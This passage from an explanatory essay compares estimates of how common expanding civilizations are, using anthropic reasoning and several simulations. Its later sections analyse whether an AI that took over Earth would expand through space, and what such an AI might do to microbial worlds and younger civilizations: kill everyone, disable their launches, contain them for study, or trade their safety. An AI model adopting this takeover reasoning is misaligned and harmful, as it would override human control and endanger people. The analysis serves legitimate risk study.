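
The 100,000 to 30 million galaxies in Hanson and colleagues' estimate include many dwarf galaxies, and the Milky Way has about as many stars as a thousand average galaxies. At the galaxy density they assume, a territory of that size would have a radius of roughly 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. With that much territory, an AI from Earth would hold the Virgo cluster and many others, but less than 0.1% of the reachable universe.

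Other estimates give it a larger share. If Olson's typical birth rate held for ten billion years, about 360 civilizations would start in a volume the size of the reachable universe, and each would get about 0.3% of it on average. In the simulated universe that best fits our observations, the Center on Long-Term Risk finds about 7,000 expanding civilizations per observable universe, and one from Earth would be slightly smaller than most. It also describes a much sparser universe with about 150.

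| Estimate | Share of the reachable universe that an expansion from Earth would hold |
|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | 0.0003% to 0.08% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 7,000 civilizations | About 0.1% |
| Olson's typical birth rate over ten billion years | About 0.3% |
| Finnveden's simulation | About 5% |
| Center on Long-Term Risk, 150 civilizations | About 31% |
| No one else, at 80% of light speed | About 50% |

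If the universe is as crowded as Hanson and colleagues think, and nothing expanded from Earth, other civilizations would quickly settle the space the AI would have taken. A neighbour at the edge of that space, travelling at half the speed of light, would reach the Milky Way in 0.5 to 3 billion years. That is far less than the delay of up to 40 billion years that Riché allows for, and most Sun-like stars would still be burning. The displaced share q would therefore be close to 1, although s, the space at stake, would be tiny.

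The AI might also come across quiet civilizations. Hanson and colleagues define R as the ratio of civilizations that reach about humanity's stage to those that become grabby. With n = 6, R would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever existed in the Milky Way. If quiet civilizations last a million years, R would have to exceed 10 million for us to expect one there now.

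The AI would have a better chance of finding living civilizations across its whole territory, since an average grabby territory includes the birthplaces of about R quiet civilizations. Most would be long dead. With n = 6, only about one in 2,500 would have arisen in the last million years before the probes came. If R is 1,000, the AI would probably find none alive, but if R is a million, it might find several hundred. A high R also makes such encounters less likely, because it makes an expansion from Earth less likely. If only one civilization in a million ever expands, an expansion from Earth is very unlikely, unless humanity or its AI differs from the others in some way that matters.

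## What our own existence says about how common others are

Our own existence is weaker evidence that technological civilizations arise easily than it first appears, because only a civilization can ask how common civilizations are. The same selection effect weakens the evidence from life's early start on Earth. Philosophers call reasoning about this kind of evidence anthropic reasoning, and they disagree on how to do it. Given the same model and observations, one method implies that we almost certainly share the observable universe with other civilizations, while another implies that we are probably alone in it.

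### Three ways to count ourselves

Finnveden introduces the problem with three guesses about how rare civilizations are. The observable universe has roughly 10²² stars.

| One civilization per | Expected number in the observable universe | Copies of our civilization, relative to the rarest case |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ stars | 1 trillion | 10²⁰ |
| 10²⁰ stars | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
| 10³⁰ stars | 0.00000001 | 1 |

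If travel between galaxies is possible, the empty sky rules out the guess of one civilization per 10¹⁰ stars, because at least one of the trillion would almost certainly have reached the Milky Way by now. It helps much less in choosing between the other two guesses, since a hundred civilizations scattered across so much space and time could plausibly all have started too far away or too late to be here.

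Our existence might be evidence about how common civilizations are. Space appears to be flat or nearly flat, which suggests that the universe is far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites a conservative estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that an exact copy of any given person lives about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ metres away. In a large enough region, a civilization exactly like ours exists somewhere even if there is only one civilization per 10³⁰ stars. If there is one per 10²⁰, the same region contains ten billion times as many copies of us. Whether that difference counts as evidence depends on the method used to reason from our existence.

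- Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we should reason as if chance had picked us from all possible observers. This means multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in our situation. If the two remaining guesses were equally likely beforehand, one civilization per 10²⁰ stars is now ten billion times as likely as one per 10³⁰.
- Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if chance had picked us from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class. What matters is the share of the group that is in our situation. If the group is all civilizations at our stage, that share is about the same for both guesses, and the odds stay even.
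- Anthropic decision theory (ADT), which Armstrong proposed in 2011, also leaves the odds even. But it tells us to choose as if deciding for every copy of ourselves, so a choice matters ten billion times as much if there is one civilization per 10²⁰ stars.

Suppose a project would do 1 unit of good on each copy of Earth that tried it if civilizations are common, and 1,000 units of harm on each copy if they are rare. Someone who uses SSA and considers only their own planet expects to lose about 500 units, so they refuse. Someone who accepts SIA is almost sure that civilizations are common, so they go ahead. Someone who follows ADT still thinks the odds are even, but they also go ahead, because they weigh ten billion units of good across all the copies if civilizations are common against 1,000 units of harm if they are rare.

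SIA and ADT therefore lead to the same actions from very different beliefs. A follower of ADT could consistently believe that humanity is probably alone and still plan as though it is not. The actions match only for people who want the greatest total good across all the copies. Finnveden points out that in a large enough universe, some copy of every scientist hallucinates each possible result of an experiment, so scientists who follow ADT in its most extreme form never learn anything from experiments. They should still act on their results, because more copies see the true result than imagine a false one.

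### Finnveden's simulation

Finnveden turns this argument into a number by estimating f, the fraction of Earth-like planets that ever produce a civilization that spreads between galaxies. He multiplies the chances that life begins, that intelligence follows, and that an intelligent civilization launches probes. For life, he borrows the very wide probability distribution of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, but centres it on one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets instead of one per planet, to make the test harder for his argument that life is common. For the chance of launching probes, he uses a range from 0.0001 to 1. He leaves out lower values on practical grounds, because if almost no civilization can launch probes, nothing people decide today will affect distant galaxies.

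He then takes account of the empty galaxy. Civilizations spreading at 80% of light speed could have reached the Milky Way by now from about N = 1.7 × 10¹⁶ suitable planets. The probability that none did is (1 − f)ᴺ, or approximately e^(−fN). If f is 10⁻¹⁵, this is about 3 in 100 million. If f is 10⁻²⁰, it is 99.98%, so observing an empty galaxy does almost nothing to distinguish that value of f from smaller ones.

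Finally, he multiplies each possibility by the chances that life and intelligence arise, because the number of copies of us is proportional to both. He leaves out the chance of launching, since what a civilization does later cannot affect whether it appears. Counting copies favours a higher f, but the empty galaxy favours a lower one, so the result is near 1/N, the value at which one civilization on average would have reached us already. The median is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. Moving the centre of the curve for life from one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets back to one per planet raises the median only to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

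The simulation covers a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, with about 100,000 random points representing 400 billion galaxies. It runs from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old, when almost no new planets are forming. At each step, a point may produce a civilization, which spreads at 80% of light speed. Finnveden leaves out any civilization that would have reached Earth by now, then finds the points that probes from Earth would reach before any other civilization.

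At the median f, Earth would get only 0.5% of the reachable universe, and others would eventually have reached nearly all of that. Lower values of f are less likely but give Earth much more space, which raises the average to about 5%. Of this 5%, others would have occupied 64% if nothing had come from Earth, and 36% would have stayed empty. This is where the displaced share of q = 0.64 comes from. (Finnveden's summary gives the split as about 70% to 30%, but 64% and 36% are the simulation's results.)

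The displaced share changes less than one might expect when he varies the assumptions.

| Assumption | Displaced share |
|---|---|
| Planets form as early as stars do, and civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to evolve | 49% |
| Probes launched at 80% of light speed never regain lost speed | 51% |
| Civilizations are visible from afar and expand at half of light speed | 56% |
| Civilizations take 2 to 4.55 billion years to evolve | 60% |
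| Main case | 64% |
| Civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years to evolve | 73% |
| Planets form 2 billion years later than in the main case, and civilizations take 4.55 to 8 billion years | 81% |

Some errors cancel out completely. If there are twice as many planets everywhere, the empty galaxy implies that f is half as large, and the number of civilizations in a given volume stays the same. If probes can regain speed along the way, errors in their top speed cancel in a similar way. Errors in the timing of planet formation do not cancel, because the timing determines how many civilizations are still to come.

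Counting copies also affects how much weight each of these cases gets. Finnveden finds that the late case at the bottom of the table gets about 7.5 times as much weight as the main case, which gets about six times as much as the early case at the top. If all three were equally plausible beforehand, the weighted average of the displaced share would be about 78%. Anyone who accepts the method should therefore probably use a share somewhat above 64%.

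Carl Shulman, who had written with Nick Bostrom about what anthropic theories imply for the evolution of intelligence, agreed with the general approach but trusted the estimates only to within a few orders of magnitude. He noted that much or most of the expected value could still lie in scenarios where Earth's territory barely overlaps with anyone else's. He also thought the range for launching was too pessimistic, since it averages only about 10%. Finnveden agreed about the average but said it hardly affects the final distribution of f. He had little confidence in that exact distribution but was much more willing to believe that the displaced share is between 30% and 95%.

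Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reaches a similar result with algebra. SIA and our arrival in an empty galaxy narrow the estimated birth rate of expanding civilizations to a range of about three orders of magnitude, however wide the initial range. The chance that at least one such civilization is visible from Earth is then 1 − v³/c³, where v is the speed of expansion and c is the speed of light. This chance is 88% if they expand at half the speed of light and 49% if they expand at 80% of it. Finding none in a thorough search of the sky could therefore count against SIA if expansion is slow, but not if it is close to light speed.

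A complete search that found no one would not greatly change what SIA implies about the distant future. By Olson's formula, the expected share of the universe that stays empty forever would then be about 5% if civilizations expand at half the speed of light, and 1% if they expand at 80% of it. Finnveden's 36% is higher because it covers only the space Earth would get, and Earth gets the most space in universes where other civilizations are rare.

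### The same evidence under SSA

The Center on Long-Term Risk applied SIA, SSA and ADT to a single model, which makes the effect of the method easy to see. The model has eight uncertain parameters:

- the number of hard steps
- their difficulty
- the delay caused by easier steps
- the chance of passing any one-off tests, such as having a suitable planet
- the longest time any planet stays habitable
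- how hostile the early universe was
- the share of civilizations that expand
- the speed at which they do so

It uses an optimistic, a middle and a pessimistic prior, which differ in the number of hard steps. The middle prior gives about a 50% chance of less than one civilization per observable universe. The evidence is the date of our arrival, the age and remaining life of our planet, and the absence of any visible expanding civilization.

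Suppose two possible universes are equally likely a priori. One has 1,000 civilizations, of which 10 match ours in date, type of planet and empty sky. The other has five civilizations, of which one matches. SIA weights each universe by the number of civilizations that match, so it favours the crowded universe by ten to one. SSA weights each by the fraction that match, which is 1% in the crowded universe and 20% in the sparse one, so it favours the sparse universe by twenty to one.

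The full model gives these chances that humanity is alone in the observable universe. The ADT figures are weights for making decisions, not probabilities.

| Method | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| SSA, compared with civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, compared with all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
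| ADT, maximizing total well-being | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| ADT, maximizing average well-being | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The priors hardly matter under SIA, but under SSA the chance that humanity is not alone ranges from 8% to 36% depending on which is used. Part of the shift towards being alone comes from observing an empty sky. This rules out universes so crowded that light from expanding civilizations would be visible everywhere by now, which make up about a quarter of the middle prior. The rest of the shift comes mainly from SSA giving more weight to universes in which our situation is typical.

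Hanson and colleagues also treat humanity as a random draw from civilizations at its stage, yet they conclude that expanding civilizations are numerous. The Center on Long-Term Risk attributes the difference to a possible error in their argument. Hanson and colleagues compare humanity with civilizations on planets that last as long as Earth when they estimate the number of hard steps, but with civilizations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years, when they argue that humanity is early.

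Much of the puzzle goes away if we consistently compare humanity either with civilizations on planets like Earth or with those on all planets. Among planets like Earth, roughly three to eight hard steps fit the evidence, but humanity is not especially early, because star formation is declining and nearly all of these civilizations will appear within about 50 billion years. Among all planets, humanity would be very early only if there were many hard steps and long-lived planets were habitable, and SSA counts heavily against that combination because it would make our position so unusual. In either case, we no longer need a wave of expanding civilizations to explain why we appeared when we did.

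The strength of this conclusion depends on prior beliefs about long-lived planets. In one test, the Center on Long-Term Risk used roughly flat priors and assumed that the longest-lived habitable planets last at least 30 billion years. Under SSA, the chance of being alone was 59%, or 40% if the evidence was only that we do not live inside an expanding civilization's territory. Another test began with a 0.3% chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Under SSA, this rose to 55%, purely because our planet and date would then be more typical. It is hard to accept such a large change in beliefs about other planets without observing any of them.

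### Problems with both assumptions

SIA has a similar problem, which Bostrom illustrated with a philosopher who bets against physicists. Suppose two theories of the universe fit all the evidence, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. SIA favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one. If an experiment then contradicts that theory, with only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the philosopher still favours the theory by a million to one. Most people think the philosopher should trust the experiment's result.

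If civilizations expand, SIA supports only a limited amount of life, because too many civilizations would have left no empty galaxy for us. It is still presumptuous, because it lets someone who knows almost nothing about how often life arises reach an estimate good to about three orders of magnitude without looking at a single other planet. Olson likes the simplicity of this result but considers SIA the weakest part of his argument, and says he would not be very surprised if SSA or something else proved more suitable.

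Finnveden defends SIA by treating Earth like any other planet. If astronomers chose a planet at random and found a civilization there, everyone would agree that civilizations are probably common. According to SIA, finding one on Earth is equally good evidence. The obvious reply is that nobody chose Earth at random, because we could not have found ourselves on a dead planet. SIA's defenders answer that we might not have existed at all, and that this possibility should count. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it should, and astronomical observations are unlikely to settle the question.

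The main difficulty for SSA is choosing the reference class. It could include only civilizations at our stage, everyone who will ever live, or only people with exactly our experiences, and SSA does not specify which is right. If it includes everyone, SSA favours slow expansion, because fast expanders would fill the universe with observers unlike us. Our own existence would then be evidence about how fast spacecraft can travel. SSA also leads to the Doomsday Argument. About 100 billion humans have lived so far, so if trillions of trillions were still to come, we would be among the very first. SSA therefore makes such a long future less likely.

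Olson adds that SSA requires a forecast of how many civilizations will arise in the far future, when it matters most whether red dwarfs can host them. In his earlier work with SSA, worse conditions for life in the early universe also increased the number of expanding civilizations he expected to see. If no civilization could have arisen much before us, we are earlier in the order of arrival, and expanding civilizations must start preventing others from arising sooner for our date to look typical.

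An infinite universe is a problem for every method, because it contains infinitely many copies of us whether civilizations are common or rare. Finnveden and the Center on Long-Term Risk both count copies in a very large but finite region, which gives definite answers but doesn't solve the philosophical problem.

Many observers in our situation might also be living in simulations run by expanding civilizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites an estimate that a civilization controlling the Virgo Supercluster could simulate 10²⁹ human lives per second. Using one part in 10¹⁷ of that capacity for a second would simulate as many people as are ever likely to live before humanity expands. When the model includes such simulations, SIA still implies that other civilizations almost certainly exist, and SSA still implies that we are probably alone.

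ADT avoids some of these problems because it doesn't prescribe beliefs, but its recommendations depend on what people value. Under the middle prior, someone who wants the greatest total well-being should give a weight of only 0.2% to being alone, while someone who wants the highest average should give it 89%, because a single civilization has much more influence on the average if there are no others. Expectations about other civilizations can reverse both answers. If war between expanders is very likely, the weight for total well-being shifts towards a universe without other civilizations, and if trade would be very profitable, the weight for average well-being shifts towards a universe with them.

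### Whose decisions count

Someone who rejects SIA can still act as if others are common, but only if they count what their copies do. Whether that makes sense depends on decision theory. Kment explains the two main views in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*. In evidential decision theory, an agent evaluates an option by what choosing it would be evidence for, while in causal decision theory they evaluate it by what they believe it would cause.

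Suppose someone on Earth is deciding whether to work on alignment, and an exact copy of them faces the same choice on a planet too far away for any signal to reach. Nothing the person does can affect the copy, so causal decision theory leaves the copy's choice out of the calculation. But if the person chooses to work on alignment, that is excellent evidence that the copy will too, so evidential decision theory counts the results on both planets. Kment thinks each theory gets some cases wrong and a new account is needed.

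Riché's estimates of how much of humanity's space others would recover depend on this choice. His 64% estimate is Finnveden's displaced share. He derived the 84% estimate from a Center on Long-Term Risk graph of the fraction of humanity's space that would stay empty without us, with each possible universe weighted by the space that copies of our civilization would get. He measured areas on the graph in pixels and found that an average of about 16% would stay empty, which leaves 84% for others.

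| What counts | Recovered share, Finnveden's model | Recovered share, Center on Long-Term Risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Earth alone | At most 1% | At most 50% |
| All exact copies, weighted by the space they get | 64% | 84% |
| All exact copies, weighted equally | Probably a little above 64% | 90% |

The figures for Earth alone are rough upper limits. Riché takes them from the probability, before counting copies, that there are fewer than three expanding civilizations per reachable universe. That probability is 99% in Finnveden's model, which starts from a deliberately low estimate of how common life is, and 50% in the other model.

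An invented example shows why the copies matter so much. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the sparse kind, a civilization like ours arises in one of every 1,000 regions the size of the reachable universe and takes the whole region. In the crowded kind, 20 arise in each region and take 5% each. If one of them disappeared, others would take 90% of its share.

Someone who counts only Earth sees 20 times as much at stake in the sparse universe as in the crowded one, so they give the sparse universe about 95% of the weight, and the average recovered share is about 4%. Someone who counts every copy of Earth sees a thousandth of all space at stake in the sparse universe and all of it in the crowded one, because the crowded universe has far more copies, even though each has less to lose. They therefore give the crowded universe 99.9% of the weight, and the average recovered share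 is about 90%.

Riché's division between the two theories does not hold for people who accept SIA. They already believe the universe is probably crowded, so they get the 64% or 84% even if they use causal decision theory and ignore their copies. If they also used evidential decision theory, they would count the copies twice. The low figures for Earth alone therefore apply to people who reject SIA and do not count their copies' choices.

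Riché favours evidential decision theory in another post in his series, *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations*, because he believes causal decision theory either conflicts with physics or cannot be combined with values that treat all copies and times alike. He also suggests that people who are unsure should mostly follow the evidential theory, since it implies that far more is at stake when there are many copies. He admits that this step is not fully rigorous. It assumes that stakes can be compared across the two theories, and it would let a theory control someone's decisions just because it implies larger effects, even if they think it is very probably false. Exact copies also might not exist, for example if the universe is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously.

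The choices of beings who are not our exact copies may also matter. Armstrong, in a comment on Finnveden's work, compares a theory in which only planets almost exactly like Earth have life, but always have it, with one in which every planet has a 50% chance of life. If we ignore how contrived the first theory is, SIA favours it by two to one, because it makes life on Earth certain. ADT combined with a concern for total well-being gives much more weight to the second theory, because many of the beings on those planets might reason as we do despite having evolved differently. *Decision-Relevance of worlds and ADT implementations* also argues for counting approximate copies, and Riché expects this to raise the recovered share above 84%. But nobody has run a model that counts them, and we can be much less sure that an alien who reasons in a similar way will make the same choice than that an exact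 copy will.

These differences are large enough to change whether takeover or extinction is worse. Suppose again that aliens do half as much good with each unit of space as humanity's descendants would, and that a misaligned AI does a tenth as much. With a displaced share of 64%, extinction is worth 0.32 per unit of space and takeover 0.1, so takeover is worse. With a displaced share of 1%, extinction is worth 0.005, so takeover is better. Someone could agree with Riché about the physics, the biology and the value of alien lives, and still reach the opposite conclusion because they do not count their copies.

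## Whether a takeover AI would expand, and how it would treat those it reached

The harm that an AI takeover of Earth would do to other civilizations depends first on whether the AI would expand. If it never left the solar system, it would leave them no worse off than human extinction would. If it did expand, the harm would also depend on what it did when it reached a planet of microbes, a younger civilization or the border of an equally powerful expander.

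### Why most goals favour expansion

A takeover AI could have reason to expand even if it didn't care about space for its own sake, because matter and energy are useful for almost any purpose. An AI that wanted to make as many copies of an object as possible could make more with two galaxies than with one, and an AI that wanted to prove theorems could run more computers. Even an AI with nothing left to build might want backups in case of accident, fuel for the distant future or a buffer against rivals.

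Expansion also takes few resources compared with what it gains. Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, point out that whoever starts an expansion has to build only the first self-replicating spacecraft, and gains control of perhaps thousands of superclusters of galaxies. Even an AI with a slight use for distant galaxies would have a reason to send the spacecraft.

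Some goals would not lead an AI to expand throughout the reachable universe. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would still settle nearby stars, since each would be only a few years' travel from the last. But Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 2.5 million light years away, and the AI would give almost no weight to anything that happened there three million years from now. It would probably stop at the edge of the Milky Way and leave nearly all of the reachable universe to others.

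An AI might also want only a fixed amount of something, but it could still have a reason to expand. Gloor's AI with a single paperclip to protect would gain a little safety from each extra galaxy. To avoid expanding for this reason, an AI would have to stop trying once success was likely enough, for example once the paperclip had a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years. Nobody knows whether training would produce AIs that stop in this way.

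An AI might also stay at home to avoid creating copies it could not supervise. A reply from a probe in Andromeda would arrive five million years after the AI sent its question, and by then a copy whose goals had changed could have become a rival. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Sergey Ivliev recalls that Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that unconstrained self-replicating probes could infect the galaxy, and suggested that advanced civilizations might refuse to build them. But software is much easier to copy exactly than a living thing, and the AI could limit how many times each probe reproduced.

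Some writers expect advanced minds to stay home and build dense, efficient computers, or to wait for the far future, when the universe will be colder and each calculation will need less energy. Critics dispute the benefit of waiting. Even if the benefit is real, an AI that planned to wait would have reason to save resources for itself rather than leave them to others. It would also have to secure the galaxies it wanted to use before cosmic expansion carried them out of range.

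A takeover AI could also fail, whatever its goals were. If it killed everyone before robots could run power stations and make computer chips, it would stop working when its machines wore out.

### AI as an explanation for the silent sky

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that AI may be why advanced civilizations are rare. As Ivliev describes the proposal, a civilization develops powerful AI, which destroys or destabilizes it before it has settled a second planet.

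This explains the silence only if the AI does not spread either. An AI that destroyed its makers and then expanded would be at least as visible as they would have been, or would already be here. The explanation therefore requires either disasters that destroy the machines along with their makers, such as a war fought with AI weapons, or AIs that cannot or will not leave home.

AI takeover would explain the absence of alien probes only if almost every civilization ended with an AI that did not expand. Suppose that a thousand civilizations arose close enough and early enough for their probes to have reached us by now, and that AI destroyed all of them. If 1% of those AIs had expanded, the chance that none had reached us would be about 1 in 23,000. For that chance to be at least 50%, no more than about one AI in 1,400 could have expanded.

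Anyone who thinks AI explains why we see no alien civilizations should therefore expect a takeover AI from Earth not to expand either, unless it would differ from the others in some important way. If it did not expand, a takeover would harm other civilizations no more than human extinction would, and few of them would be expanding anyway.

Sergey Popov argued in May 2026 that AI could keep civilizations at home without destroying them. In his account, as societies became too complex for people to manage, they would hand their largest decisions to AI, which would see no point in expanding because the main motives for expansion were prestige and romance. But an AI that cared about neither could still want to expand to get resources.

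### Quiet expansion

Ivliev, writing in June 2026, agrees with Popov that AI might give up flags and empires, but expects it to make backups. He argues that the decisive threshold comes when machines can build, repair and extend an industry in space without people or supplies from home. He guesses humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold. Beyond it, he argues, sending probes to other stars takes so few resources that some civilizations would surely do it.

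His example is a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed. Its kinetic energy is 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Roughly 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light years, so one launch a year would cover them in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more, they would number between a million and a billion within a few million years. Even at this low speed, a probe could cross the galaxy's disk in about 10 million years.

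Ivliev expresses the motive as an inequality, pV > c. Here p is the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilization with no backups, V is the value the civilization places on its own survival and knowledge, and c is the share of its energy that backups would use. Since c is tiny, even a small p should be enough. The inequality is only a rough guide, because it assumes that backups would remove the whole risk and compares a value with a share of energy without putting them on a common scale. It still shows why an AI without grand ambitions could expand just to protect itself and its knowledge.

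He expects these probes to be small, spend most of their time dormant, use little energy and reproduce only within fixed limits, so a galaxy full of them would look untouched from a distance.

This does not remove the Fermi paradox, and Ivliev does not claim it does. If an old civilization nearby had passed the threshold, its quiet probes should be in the solar system by now, so he concludes there probably never was one. But searches for alien artefacts on the Moon and asteroids have barely begun, and a small, inactive probe could easily have been missed. The absence of known artefacts is therefore weaker evidence than the absence of large-scale engineering.

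A larger problem is that quietness would have to be nearly universal. Ivliev rejects the idea that every civilization stays at home, because a single exception could seed a huge region. By the same reasoning, a single loud expander could fill such a region with visible engineering. His reasons for quietness, such as protecting living worlds and controlling replication, suit a cautious civilization better than an AI trying to get as much as possible from every star.

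If a takeover AI from Earth expanded quietly, it would do other civilizations much less harm. Most planets and starlight would stay available, so new civilizations could still evolve, and distant ones could settle the same galaxies unless the AI's probes stopped them. For these civilizations, the result would be closer to human extinction than to the usual picture of AI takeover.

### Searches for waste heat

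A civilization that runs on starlight must eventually release nearly all of that energy into space as heat, whatever it uses the energy for. Machinery at about room temperature gives off most of this heat as infrared light with a wavelength of around 10 micrometres. A galaxy whose inhabitants captured most of its starlight would therefore look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

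The G-HAT project looked for such galaxies in data from WISE, an infrared space telescope. Ivliev reports that the project found no galaxy obviously dominated by such a civilization.

Lower levels of energy use are harder to rule out, because interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. We also see distant galaxies as they were long ago. A galaxy 300 million light years away that an AI took over 200 million years ago would still look natural from Earth. The infrared results, like the empty sky in general, are therefore weak evidence against fast expanders that started recently.

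### Whether civilizations like ours usually expand

The economist Robin Hanson uses the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will produce a visible, expanding civilization. If the filter is early, life or intelligence rarely appears. If it is late, civilizations like ours are common, but something usually stops them before they expand.

In 2010 Katja Grace argued that SIA favours a late filter. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* considers a case with four planets. With an early filter, only one develops life, and the chance that it is ours is 1 in 4. With a late filter, all four develop life, so we are certain to exist. If the two filters were equally likely beforehand, our existence makes the late one four times as likely as the early one. There are billions of billions of real planets, so the shift could be enormous. The post's author first objected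 to the argument, then withdrew the objection and accepted it.

Grace's *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future filters* extends the conclusion to two other methods. Under SSA, successful expansion would create huge numbers of observers unlike us, so our situation is more typical if expansion is rare. The third method, full non-indexical conditioning, favours hypotheses that make it more likely that someone with exactly our experiences exists somewhere. This is more likely if more civilizations reach our stage, so the method also favours a late filter. Grace concludes that anyone who finds one of the three methods plausible should raise their estimate of the obstacles ahead, without needing to decide which is right.

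*SIA won't doom you* objects that arguments about the Great Filter depend on time. We know roughly how old the galaxy is and when we appeared in it. If other civilizations reached our stage only recently, they have not had time to reach us, so the silence does not show that they usually fail.

Olson and Ord take this into account in a model that includes when civilizations appear and how fast they spread. Let γ be the rate at which civilizations like ours arise in empty space, x the share of them that go on to expand, and v their speed. The number that find themselves in our position, in empty space at the present date, is proportional to

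γ × exp(−γxv³K)

where K is a constant that depends on the history of planet formation. The exponential is the fraction of space that no expander has reached. If x is small, γ can be very large before expanders fill the sky, which allows many more civilizations like ours to exist.

Olson and Ord treat every power of ten for γ within a very wide range as equally likely. Adding up the civilizations in our position across that range multiplies the original probability of each x by 1/x, and that of each v by 1/v³. The constant K drops out, so the result does not depend on exactly when humanity appeared.

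They illustrate the effect on speed with someone who initially considers top speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed equally likely. The table adds a similar case for x, in which someone considers it equally likely that one civilization in 1,000 expands or that one in 10 does.

| Evidence | Probability that expansion is slow | Probability that expansion is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Before counting our existence | 50% | 50% |
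| After applying SIA | 99.9% | 99% |
| After a search that would find 30% of visible expanders finds none | 73% | 99% |
| After a search that would find all of them finds none | 50% | 99% |

Finding no expanding civilizations would be evidence against slow expansion, because slow expanders would be visible long before they arrived. It would not change the estimate of x, because the number of visible expanders depends on γ and x only through their product. Astronomers therefore could not tell whether civilizations are common but rarely expand, or rare but often expand. Olson and Ord leave open how many expanders the existing astronomical data would have revealed.

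If a civilization's chance of expanding is its chance of surviving long enough multiplied by its chance of then choosing to expand, SIA lowers our estimates of both. Olson and Ord infer that every independent danger that all civilizations face is probably greater than it looks. AI takeover is such a danger only when the AI does not expand, because the model counts expansion by an AI as a successful expansion. SIA therefore favours extinction and AIs that do not expand over both aligned and misaligned expansion. It does not by itself change the probability that an expansion would be misaligned if one happened.

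If expanding civilizations simulate people like us in large numbers, SIA favours universes where expansion is common. When the Center on Long-Term Risk included such simulations in its model, SIA no longer implied doom. This result is more encouraging for civilizations in general than for us. If we live in a simulation, it will probably end before we expand, because simulating settled galaxies would take far more computation than simulating an early civilization. If we do not, the simulated people are not in our position, and the original argument for doom still applies.

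Pessimism about whether civilizations expand may cancel out in decisions about the distant future. If expansion is a hundred times less likely, there are a hundred times as many civilizations in our position, but each has a hundredth of the chance of affecting other galaxies. Someone choosing for all of them should therefore give likely and unlikely expansion roughly their initial weights. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a universe that best fits our observations, in which about 2.5% of civilizations like ours expand. It also describes one that someone using anthropic decision theory (ADT) to maximize total well-being should bet on, in which about 90% do.

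### Planets with only simple life

If an AI from Earth did expand, it might reach many planets with nothing more complex than microbes. How much it would gain by using one depends on what it wanted. Earth intercepts less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that wanted energy would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let light reach a similar planet. An AI that wanted building material would give up more by sparing one. Earth has about half the total mass of the solar system's rocky planets, and taking it apart would need only about a week of the Sun's energy output.

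Alien life would be worth studying, because billions of years of evolution could have produced molecules and chemical reactions that even a very capable AI would find hard to predict. Ivliev lists scientific observation among the reasons to send probes, and suggests that ethical limits might lead the probes to observe living worlds from nearby airless bodies. A misaligned AI might be curious but lack those ethical limits, and it might have no further use for the planet once it had sampled every species and recorded every genome.

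A takeover AI would have little reason to sterilize a planet just to prevent a future rival. A civilization might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve there, if one ever did, and the AI's machines in the same planetary system could intervene at any time.

If the AI spared the planet, a civilization could appear there one day, but the AI would already hold the surrounding stars. The small reserves that an aligned civilization might leave would have the same limitation.

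### Younger civilizations

A civilization at humanity's stage could not defend itself against an expanding AI. If one of Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion probes hit a planet without braking, it would release as much energy as 200,000 megatons of TNT.

The civilization would still be a potential rival, because within a century or two it might build its own AI and launch probes towards galaxies that the first AI had not yet reached. The first AI would therefore have a strong reason to stop it from expanding. It could do this by killing everyone, but also by leaving machines in the system to disable any launch.

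An AI that expected to meet other expanders might choose to contain a civilization so that it could learn how civilizations develop and what they tend to value. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that expanding civilizations might simulate others for this purpose, and studying a living civilization would help make those simulations accurate. As with microbes, the AI might lose interest once it had learned enough, though this would take longer if the civilization kept changing.

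The AI might also be able to trade the civilization's safety for something it wants. For example, another expander that cared about alien lives might offer a few border galaxies if the AI kept everyone in its territory safe. The AI couldn't accept if it had already killed them, so it has a reason to wait while such an offer remains possible.

Finally, the AI might worry about how a more powerful actor it could meet would judge it. Suppose the AI holds a million galaxies with 100 billion stars each. By sparing one inhabited system, it would give up about 10⁻¹⁷ of its territory. If destroying the system raised the chance of losing 1% of that territory by one in a trillion, the expected loss would be 10⁻¹⁴ of its territory, a thousand times what it would give up by sparing the system.

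Such a small probability could just as easily count against mercy, because the civilization might escape and become a threat, or strangers might mistake mercy for weakness. The AI would have to compare several tiny risks with almost no evidence about them. If every old civilization reaches the same limit to technology, the AI would also have fewer stronger strangers to fear, although it could still face a larger neighbour or an alliance.

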